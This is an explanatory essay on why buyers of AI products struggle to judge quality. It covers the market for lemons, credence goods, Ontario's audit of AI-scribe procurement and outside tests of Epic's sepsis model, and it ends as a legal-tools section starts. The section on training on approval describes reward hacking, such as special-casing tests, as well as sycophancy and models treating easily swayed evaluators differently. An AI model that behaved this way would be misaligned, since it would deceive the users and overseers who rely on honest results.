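# How AI products can win over buyers who cannot judge them

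## Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a trade knows more about the product's quality than the other. The owner of a used car, for example, knows how well it starts on a cold morning, but the buyer does not. Many buyers of AI products are in the same position. A small firm that buys a chatbot for tax questions can see that the answers are quick and fluent, but only an accountant could tell whether they are right, and the firm probably bought the chatbot to spend less on accountants.

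With AI, the difficulty starts before the sale, because developers improve their models partly by asking people to rate the output and then adjusting the model until the ratings go up. An evaluator is whoever scores or approves the output, whether a buyer, a review panel, a user, a paid rater or another AI. Non-expert evaluators lack the knowledge, time or information to tell correct output from output that only looks correct. If a company selects or trains a system on their approval, the system may get better at its job or only at winning approval. A good part of the problem would exist even without training, and the economics of bad used cars explains why.

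### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens to a market when only the sellers know the quality of what they are selling. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car, and economists now use it for any low-quality product that buyers cannot tell from a good one before they buy.

In a dollar version of the example, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly. Any buyer would value the same car 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they will pay only what the average car is worth to them. The average owner values their car at $1,000, so buyers offer $1,500. Owners who value their cars at more than $1,500 keep them. That removes the best quarter of the cars and lowers the average, so buyers lower their offer and the owners of the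 next-best cars leave too.

| Round | Buyers offer | Owners still willing to sell | What those cars are worth to a buyer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | 75% | $1,125 |
| 2 | $1,125 | 56% | $844 |
| 3 | $844 | 42% | $633 |
| 4 | $633 | 32% | $475 |

By the tenth round, the offer is about $113 and 94% of the owners have left the market. Akerlof solved for the end point directly. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3*p*/4 to buyers, so nobody buys at any price. Although nobody in the example lies, the loss comes to $500 a car.

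Whether the market collapses completely depends on what the cars are worth. If the worst car were worth $1,000 to its owner instead of nothing, the average buyer would pay $2,250 and every owner would sell. Akerlof's remark about incentives depends less on these values. When buyers judge by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A developer who halves an error rate that customers cannot see pays the full cost of the work but shares the benefit with every competitor.

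In *Machine learning models and the market for lemons* (2023), Andrew Wheeler argued that predictive models fit this description. Wheeler, who sells consulting on such models, had seen a rival advertise the "most accurate" models of population health, a claim most healthcare systems cannot check. The same post mentions a system for flagging police officers who may need early intervention, which was priced at $900,000 although nobody had evaluated it. This example fits Akerlof's account badly, because his buyers know they cannot judge quality and lower their offers. Buyers who do not know this will pay full price for a lemon, so the market does not shrink.

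### Before purchase, after use, or never

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them from goods that they can judge only by using them, such as used cars. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. Even when the car runs again, the customer cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only a minor adjustment.

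Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sorted the ways in which a seller can exploit this. An expert may undertreat, selling a simple fix for a serious problem, or overtreat, selling a serious fix for a simple one. An expert may also overcharge, doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of physicians and their families. So the same operation can be a credence good for one patient and much less of one for another, depending on what the patient knows. (For the goods that buyers can judge, the standard examples, as in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, are clothes before purchase and wine after it.)

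Most AI products have features of all these kinds. Customers can compare price, speed and tone in a free trial, and they learn by use whether generated code runs. Many never learn whether a risk score is accurate, or whether a summary of a long document left out the one clause that mattered. The car-repair frauds are possible here too. A provider undertreats when it quietly passes a hard question to a cheap model. Providers of language models can overcharge because they commonly bill by the token, a fragment of text, and customers have trouble checking the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) classifies these services as credence goods for that reason. Economists have also begun to run credence-goods markets with AI agents as the traders, as in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026).

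### When sellers can chase the score

The car owners in Akerlof's model can only sell or keep their cars, not change them. A software company can decide what to work on, which makes the problem worse.

Suppose an evaluator scores a product by adding the quality they can see to noticeable features such as a confident tone or an attractive dashboard. In symbols, score = *v* × quality + features, where *v* is the share of quality visible to the evaluator, from 0 to 1. A seller has 100 hours to divide between the two. Quality is 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, and features are 5 times the square root of theirs. Each extra hour on either therefore adds less than the one before, and the same number of hours produces twice as much quality as features. The score is highest when one more hour on either would raise it by the same amount, which happens when the ratio of hours on quality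 to hours on features is 4*v*² to 1.

| Share of quality the buyer sees | Hours on quality | Hours on features | Actual quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 89 | 112 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 |
| 25% | 20 | 80 | 45 | 56 |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A conscientious seller might keep spending 80 hours on quality even though the buyer sees only a quarter of it. That seller scores 45 and loses to a competitor whose product is half as good but scores 56.

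Buyers can end up favoring features over quality without anyone planning it. Suppose 100 finished products vary independently in features and quality, with both following the same bell curve. A buyer scores each product on its features plus a quarter of its quality, and picks the highest score. On average, the chosen product will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in features and about 0.6 in quality. The buyer still gains some quality because, in this example, work on features does not take time away from work on quality. When it does, pursuing a higher score can lower quality. Evaluator-directed persuasion is output that raises an evaluator's approval without raising quality, and that exists because somebody selected or rewarded approval. The definition does not require the company or the model to intend to deceive.

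The sum leaves out the real value that noticeable features often have. A clear layout saves time, and a polite answer is more pleasant than a rude one. A high score for a polished product is therefore evidence of a fooled buyer only if the buyer would have chosen differently after seeing its less noticeable features.

### The usual remedies and what they need

Markets where buyers cannot see quality still function, and Akerlof listed some of the institutions that help them work, including guarantees, brand names and licences.

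Reputation deters cheating because customers who feel cheated stop buying. This only works if they find out that the product was bad, and if the seller has a name worth protecting. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points to a growing number of small providers with less reputation to lose.

A warranty moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. It works only if the buyer can notice a failure and prove it to a third party, which is easy for a dead battery and hard for a slightly wrong forecast.

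Certification replaces the buyer's judgement with an expert's. It needs a certifier who can measure what matters to the buyer, under conditions like the buyer's own.

Buyers must be able to trust and use the information a seller discloses, and even then they may gain nothing. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models an expert who sets prices and runs a diagnostic test, and whom a monitor may force to report the result honestly. With enough monitoring, the expert chooses a fully revealing test but sets prices that leave the client no better off.

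Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that competition alone can keep experts honest under fairly strict conditions. Customers must be alike, getting the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another must be costly, and either customers must be able to verify which treatment they received or the law must make experts liable for providing too little. Wheeler offers a practical form of verification, advising buyers of predictive models to give the vendor their 2019 records, ask for a forecast of 2020, and check it against the actual results themselves. This works only for buyers who have records with known outcomes, so it would not help the firm with the tax chatbot.

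### Why hiring an expert may not help

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in the essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that paying someone who can judge, the obvious answer for that firm, often fails. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer protected his wife and sons from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment in Europe, but he had no way to pick the farmer's method out of all the remedies on offer.

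Offering more money attracts more candidates, including frauds. To tell a real expert from a plausible one, the buyer needs some of the expertise they are trying to buy. Hiring an adviser to choose doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer then has to choose the adviser. For example, a manager who cannot program sees a working screen, but much of the difference between good and bad code is in what it will cost to maintain years later.

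Buyers who lack expertise can still judge a product if they get feedback on its results. A physician who treats a thousand patients and carefully counts the deaths can learn that a treatment works without knowing why, and clinical trials rely on this. The king had one attempt and no data. Wentworth's argument therefore applies most strongly to rare purchases with slow or invisible results, and much less to anything a buyer can try a hundred times and score.

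### A dispute about air conditioners

Two years later, Wentworth gave an everyday example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) and ended up testing it at home. It was the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with a single hose and 4.7 stars out of 5. Such a unit takes air from the room, cools part of it, and blows the rest, now hot, out of the window. Outside air then leaks in to replace it. A second hose would avoid this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine but do not connect the machine with the warm air leaking in elsewhere. Wentworth's other example was business software, which managers buy because of its dashboards. Wentworth then turned to AI, arguing that a system trained on what people label good will also learn whatever they wrongly label good.

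Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, doubted the example. The exhaust is much hotter than the air outside, so the unit still removes a good deal of heat. Christiano calculated the share of cooling lost as (outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature). At 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F in the exhaust, that gives 20%, and Christiano's overall estimate was 25–30%. The official efficiency rating already included part of this loss, and many people accept the rest in return for a machine that is easier to set up. Christiano thought buyers might be overlooking a loss of about 10%.

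Wentworth found that 80% of the rating's weight fell on a test with outdoor air only 3°F warmer than the room, a condition under which leaking air hardly matters, so the certifier was measuring the wrong thing. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth then specified a test that would measure the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature. Wentworth predicted that a second hose would widen the gap by at least 50% and probably double it, while Christiano expected it to widen the gap by 33–43%.

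Both were wrong. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that a second hose, made of cardboard, gave a gain of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room had stayed 13°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, probably because of cool neighbouring rooms or slow warming, so the planned measure included cooling that the air conditioner had not done. Using the room with the machine off as the baseline, Wentworth calculated 2.6°F of cooling with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about double. Wentworth stressed that this second analysis came after the results. It is also sensitive to the baseline, since subtracting the indoor–outdoor gaps instead gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, a ratio of about 1.6. Christiano kept to 25–30%, then moved to 35–40% after allowing for humidity.

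By the end, Wentworth and Christiano were fairly close on the physics but still disagreed about the buyers. Wentworth reasoned that a spare hose costs about $20 and the machine $300 to $500, so anyone who understood the defect would pay to fix it. Christiano thought Wentworth misread what owners of portable units want, and other commenters pointed out that the single-hose unit had still cooled the room. One of them counted 3 two-hose units among 694 models at a large Dutch retailer and took this as proof that the market was serving people who need cooling a few days a year. But the count would be the same if buyers didn't know what they were missing, so ratings and sales cannot settle the disagreement. Wentworth also conceded that a hand-picked example would have been weak evidence about markets in general even if the test had gone perfectly.

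Two capable people needed many hours to get this far with an air conditioner. Claims that an AI product has fooled its buyers need at least as much care. They require a measure of quality that does not depend on the buyers, and some reason to think the buyers would have chosen differently had they known.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Typically, people first compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how evaluators would rate an answer. The main model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

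The reward model learns the score from the earlier sum, and it learns about quality only as far as the raters could see it. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding model can special-case the tests so that they pass while the program stays broken. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Raters who like to hear that they are right can unintentionally teach it to a model.

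Training is only one route by which a poor product can come to look good, and evidence for one route is often weak evidence for another. Four things need separate proof:

- Presentation by the seller: people at the vendor choose which claims, demonstrations and test results the buyer sees. The evidence would be the vendor's claims set beside an independent measurement of the same product.
- Selection on approval: somebody chooses among finished products or versions by how evaluators score them. The evidence would be the scores behind the choice, together with a separate measure on which the winner is no better than the versions it beat.
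- Training on approval: a developer changes a model's parameters so that its outputs score higher with evaluators. The evidence would be the same model before and after training, with approval rising and correctness failing to follow.
- Evaluator targeting: a model behaves differently towards evaluators who are easier to sway. The evidence would be one model on one task, with nothing changed except what the model can tell about the evaluator, and a difference in what it does.

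## Ontario's purchase of AI note-takers for doctors

The Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which are programs that record a consultation and draft the medical note. All 20 had submitted sample notes with mistakes in them, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), even though the province had medical professionals check the bidders' samples. AI scribes should be easier to buy well than most AI products, because a doctor who has just seen a patient is well placed to judge a written summary of the visit.

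Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. The list took effect in April 2025. Clinics can buy a scribe from it at a discount, but they can still buy any other product.

### How a vendor got onto the list

In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those who did moved on to a second stage, in which they could earn up to 530 points.

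| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Security controls, apart from the next two rows | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Outside audit of security (a "SOC 2 Type 2" report) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
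| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business matters, such as interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points, or 70% of the maximum, and Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion. A bidder could therefore score zero for accuracy (20 points), bias controls (10) and all three security rows (93 in total) and still reach 407 points. That is 36 more than it needed and 2 more than the average approved vendor scored.

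The real vendors did better than this on security and accuracy, but accuracy still made almost no difference to whether they passed. The average vendor scored 405 points, only 12 of them for accuracy, and would have passed with the other 393.

Presence in Ontario mattered far more. This criterion covered local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of the headquarters. It was worth 159 of the 530 points, and the pass mark was 371, so a company with no ties to Ontario had to earn every other point. Losing one point for requesting a change to the contract would fail it, even if its notes were perfect. A company with full marks for local presence needed only 212 of the other 371 points, or 57%. A province may have good reasons to favour local suppliers, and experience with Ontario's clinics may well make a scribe more useful there, but the location of a company's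 headquarters doesn't affect whether its scribe records the right drug.

In the earlier calculation of hours spent on quality and features, the seller neglected quality because the buyer could see only part of it. Ontario's evaluators could see the mistakes, but the scoring gave vendors much the same reason to neglect accuracy. Raising an accuracy score from the average of 12 to a perfect 20 would have earned a vendor 8 points, perhaps after months of engineering. A vendor that had asked for many changes to the contract could have gained more by dropping those requests.

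### What the evaluators found

Supply Ontario gave all the vendors the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked. The auditors went through these evaluators' comments on the 20 approved systems and counted the mistakes:

- Nine systems made things up. Some notes referred the patient for therapy or ordered blood tests that nobody on the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also found a statement that there were no masses, although the recordings contained no discussion of this.
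- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six of these did so in both.

Two recordings are enough to show that mistakes were common across the market, but too few to rank the vendors. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in one consultation out of ten would still produce two notes without a serious mistake 81% of the time.

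The tests are also old. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian healthcare, complained in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the auditors had described "2024-era scribes" and reported nothing about current use. Newer systems probably make fewer mistakes, so 12 out of 20 is not a reliable error rate for today's products. But a newer scribe would earn just as little credit for accuracy under the same scoring table.

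The evaluators knew what the notes should have contained, so they could judge them, and they recorded the mistakes. Under the scoring rules, however, a wrong drug lost a vendor only a few points out of 530. The Ontario case is therefore evidence about buying rules and shows nothing about what the models had learned. Language models commonly invent and omit things, and they would do so even if no vendor had ever trained one to please an evaluator. The published scores also don't show that worse scribes beat better ones, because they cover only the vendors that Supply Ontario approved.

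### Taking the vendors' word

The doctors who chose from the list knew much less than the evaluators. Supply Ontario told them in its launch notice, *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), that approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". Doctors would be unlikely to guess from this that most of the products had recorded the wrong drug in a test.

The auditors found that much of the evidence on security and privacy came from the vendors themselves. Vendors confirmed that they processed and stored data in Canada, but nobody asked for proof. They described how they guarded against bias, but did not have to supply test results. All 20 vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 handed in no outside security report or certificate, and five handed in no threat or privacy assessments. The bidding rules let vendors give a date for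 supplying documents later, which may explain some of the gaps.

However, Supply Ontario's page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, says that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". Most readers would take this to mean that every approved vendor had provided one.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that this reliance on vendors matters more than the invented details in the notes. The economics of credence goods supports their argument. Doctors can compare a note with what they remember of the visit, so they learn something about a scribe's accuracy by using it. But they can use a scribe for years without learning where the company keeps the recordings or who can open them. Security is therefore what most needs an outside check, and Supply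 Ontario often accepted a declaration instead.

A signed declaration gives a buyer some protection, because a buyer who catches a vendor in a lie may be able to end the contract. But like a warranty, it deters cheating only if somebody can find out that it is false. In June 2026, *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, 2026) reported that the website of ADGScribe, one of the approved products, carried testimonials from doctors who do not appear to exist. Testimonials earned no points in the scoring, but doctors choosing a product could read them. The testimonials and the declarations are both ways for the seller to present its product, and neither requires the AI to have learned anything about persuasion.

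### Supply Ontario and the minister reply

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected giving them more weight, replying that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together weighted them appropriately.

This defence is weak because the first stage didn't test anything. A requirement that every bidder must meet doesn't need points as well if the buyer checks it, but here vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements. They declared that their notes were comprehensive, and 17 of the 20 then left out important details in the second stage.

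Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which would probably help more than heavier weights. If it had doubled the points for accuracy from 20 to 40, a bidder with zero for accuracy could still have scored 510 out of 550, well above a 70% pass mark of 385. With that pass mark, a zero guarantees failure only on a criterion worth more than 30% of the points. A minimum score works at any weight because points for other criteria, such as local presence, cannot make up for missing it. However, the agency's reply mentions minimums only as a way to emphasise security and privacy, so it is unclear whether accuracy will have one.

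The agency accepted the other recommendations, though some of its promises were weak. It will require vendors to provide results of bias tests but leave the testing to them. All current scribe contracts now require yearly outside security audits. The agency has promised only to "work with vendors to determine the feasibility" of making doctors confirm that they have reviewed a note.

That last item matters because review by doctors was the government's main answer to the audit. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that doctors make the final decisions and that the mistakes had come up in testing, not in real use. He also said the systems save each doctor about five hours a week, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). His point about testing is weak because Ontario then approved the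 systems that had made the mistakes.

A better argument is that doctors review the notes. A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit has a good chance of catching a wrong drug. Omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what should have been there. Checking also takes time. If a scribe saves five hours a week for a doctor with 100 visits, that is three minutes a visit, and one minute of careful reading would use up a third of it. OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. The auditors did not measure how many mistakes doctors catch, so the audit does not show how well this safeguard works.

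### What live demonstrations would change

The auditors also recommended mandatory live demonstrations. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to "consider" them.

In the original tests, vendors produced the notes offline, out of the evaluators' sight, and signed a statement that the notes were unedited. The auditors warned that a vendor could have altered the notes or run the recordings through its program several times. Running them several times would not have made the statement false. If a scribe gets the drug wrong in half of its attempts, a vendor that makes five attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one note with the right drug, and can submit that note unedited.

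The auditors reported this as a risk and did not accuse any vendor of doing it. The results suggest that most vendors didn't, or did it badly, because 12 of them submitted notes with the wrong drug. Still, a live demonstration would remove the risk. If evaluators watched a single attempt, the scribe in the example would again have a 50% chance, and no employee could edit the note before they saw it.

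A seller could also prepare for a live demonstration by running it on a larger, more expensive model than customers will get, or by adjusting its templates if it can guess what kind of consultation to expect. Actors reading a script in a quiet room make the task easier than it is in a clinic, where people interrupt each other and speak with many accents. Evaluators also see how fast the note appears and how neat it looks, and may give credit for that under other headings. If they do, the earlier sum implies that sellers will work on speed and neatness.

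One or two demonstrations would also be too few. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake from a scribe that errs in one consultation out of ten, evaluators need 29 consultations. Instead of sitting through 29 demonstrations by each of 20 vendors, Supply Ontario could run each scribe itself on a few dozen recordings that the vendors had never heard, much as Wheeler advised buyers of predictive models to check forecasts against their own records. Outside researchers have tested vendors' accuracy claims for hospital software and legal research tools. But neither demonstrations nor tests would have helped much under Ontario's scoring, because the evaluators had already seen serious mistakes without a demonstration, and accuracy would still have been worth 20 points.

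Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence for an AI scribe. A national advisory group set the requirements, helped test the vendors and watched live demonstrations, according to *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's record of a meeting where both Infoway and the Auditor General presented. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated their scribe as valuable and about three-quarters said it saved them time.

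Those are good results for a tool meant to reduce paperwork. But they are users' opinions, and a scribe that left a detail out of one note in ten could get the same ratings if users didn't notice. The ratings don't show whether the demonstrations led Infoway to more accurate products. Participants at the meeting pointed out that accuracy and bias can change as vendors update their systems, so even a thorough test before purchase will go out of date.

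### England's guidance

On 27 April 2025, the day Ontario's list took effect, NHS England, which leads England's health service, issued guidance on scribes. A scribe that wrote summaries for the patient's record would count as a medical device and need the appropriate certification, as Yadhavi Analinkumar and Victoria McCarron of the law firm Burges Salmon explained in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*. The Ontario auditors cited this as a better approach, noting that NHS organisations were to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator.

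However, Class I is the lowest class. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification from an outside body, according to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes one scribe, TORTUS, as "self-declared as a Class I medical device". So the English rule also relied partly on the vendor's own declaration, although the manufacturer of a registered device has a legal duty to keep monitoring it after the sale.

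England's supplier list relies on vendors even more openly. In January 2026, NHS England (2026) opened what it calls a self-certified registry. According to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, suppliers had to provide evidence of their product's benefits, but case studies were enough. NHS England checks only that applications are complete. By October 2026, its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers, and local organisations were solely responsible for judging them.

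England asks more of those local organisations than Ontario asked of its clinics. NHS England's current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* recommends that buyers ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, including validation by clinicians. Users should approve every output before anyone acts on it. Buyers should also audit the notes after purchase, using data they collect and analyse independently of the manufacturer. A hospital that audits 500 notes will learn far more about its scribe than Ontario did from two recordings, and will get the kind of repeated feedback that Wentworth thought could make up for a lack of expertise.

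The drawback is that each organisation must do this work for itself, and a small practice may lack the staff and records to do it well. Ontario's single test at least used the same two consultations for every vendor. A central test with more recordings, followed by local audits, would combine the advantages of both.

The device rule that the Ontario auditors admired lasted only two and a half months after their report. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA published guidance under which scribes that only transcribe or summarise for a clinician to review are not medical devices, though products that suggest diagnoses or act without review still are. The Royal College of Physicians objected that summarising already involves judging what is important enough to include, and that clinicians and hospitals would now bear more of the responsibility for mistakes.

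The college also worried that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. In one of the MHRA's own examples, a scribe that only summarises is not a medical device, but an identical scribe becomes one if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A vendor can therefore avoid device regulation for such a scribe by withdrawing the claim, without changing how it writes notes.

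## Sepsis alerts and legal research tools tested by outsiders

Many hospitals and law firms have adopted AI tools that university researchers later found to be less reliable than their makers had claimed. These buyers should be hard to fool, because they employ people who can recognise a sick patient or a misread court ruling. But hospitals often switch on sepsis alerts without testing them at all, whereas Ontario's evaluators at least saw the mistakes that their scoring rules then discounted.

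### Epic's sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and held 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. In 2018 it released a model that uses a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

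The model came with Epic's record system, so hospitals that already used Epic did not have to look for another supplier. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it. Epic listed its accuracy as 76% to 83% in a fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

That figure is the "area under the curve", which researchers usually write as a decimal, here 0.76 to 0.83. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Tossing a coin would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

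### What the Michigan researchers counted

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that in about 37 of every 100 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient without sepsis. Epic's figures implied 17 to 24.

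The researchers also looked at what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the resulting rates. Scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays, they look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
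| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Each of the usual measures uses a different part of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert. Here it is 22 out of 66, or 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the cases.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right. Here it is 22 out of 180, or 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.
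- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert. Here it is 776 out of 934, or 83%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of patients with no alert who really have no sepsis. Here it is 776 out of 820, or 95%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 95% of patients who get no alert are free of sepsis. But 93% of all the patients were free of sepsis, so a doctor learns very little from the absence of an alert. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The model classified 798 of the 1,000 stays correctly, while a hospital that assumed nobody had sepsis would get 934 right, even though it would miss all 66 cases.

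The timing of the alerts makes them even less useful. A patient who develops sepsis on the sixth day may have set off an alert on the first, when there was nothing to find. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that staff would have had to examine 109 patients to catch one case that would begin within the next four hours.

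### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a small sample does not explain the gap. But Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it by when clinicians acted, while the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but considered billing codes too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients.

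Dating sepsis by treatment can make a late prediction look early. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The first model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score may jump a few minutes later. If the official start of sepsis is even later, the jump counts as a successful prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital supports this explanation. The first model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

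### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. But the model already caught only one in three cases, and raising the threshold can only lower that share. The area under the curve, 0.63, does not depend on the threshold, so the objection does not apply to it.

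Epic's better argument was about patients whom clinicians had overlooked. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports the company's calculation that the model would have flagged 183 of these patients at Michigan, or 7% of all sepsis cases. An alert might have saved some of their lives. To flag them, the model would have issued alerts in about 6,900 hospital stays, or roughly 38 stays for each overlooked patient.

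The company also cited a study of about 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study compared patients before and after a hospital turned on the alerts, so other changes in care may have contributed.

Finally, Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its full formula and accuracy figures. This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but the formula does not show how often the model will be wrong at a particular hospital, and the accuracy figures were in dispute.

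### The second version

Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic released the new version in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after each had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outsiders confirmed the vendor's claim. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

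Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

The researchers' 60% excludes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, because the model gives no reliable score that early without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model catches 42% of the cases there, though some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

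The headline figure also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for version 2 when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when every score counts separately. Counting every score separately also gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting each stay once suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while counting every score is closer to a nurse's experience of repeated alerts.

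According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Buyers who cannot tell the two versions apart have little reason to change, though the work of switching may also have put them off.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

American lawyers have long relied on two research services, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Business Law Today (2024) describes them as the "gold standard" of legal research. Both companies added AI tools in late 2023, after courts began to punish lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

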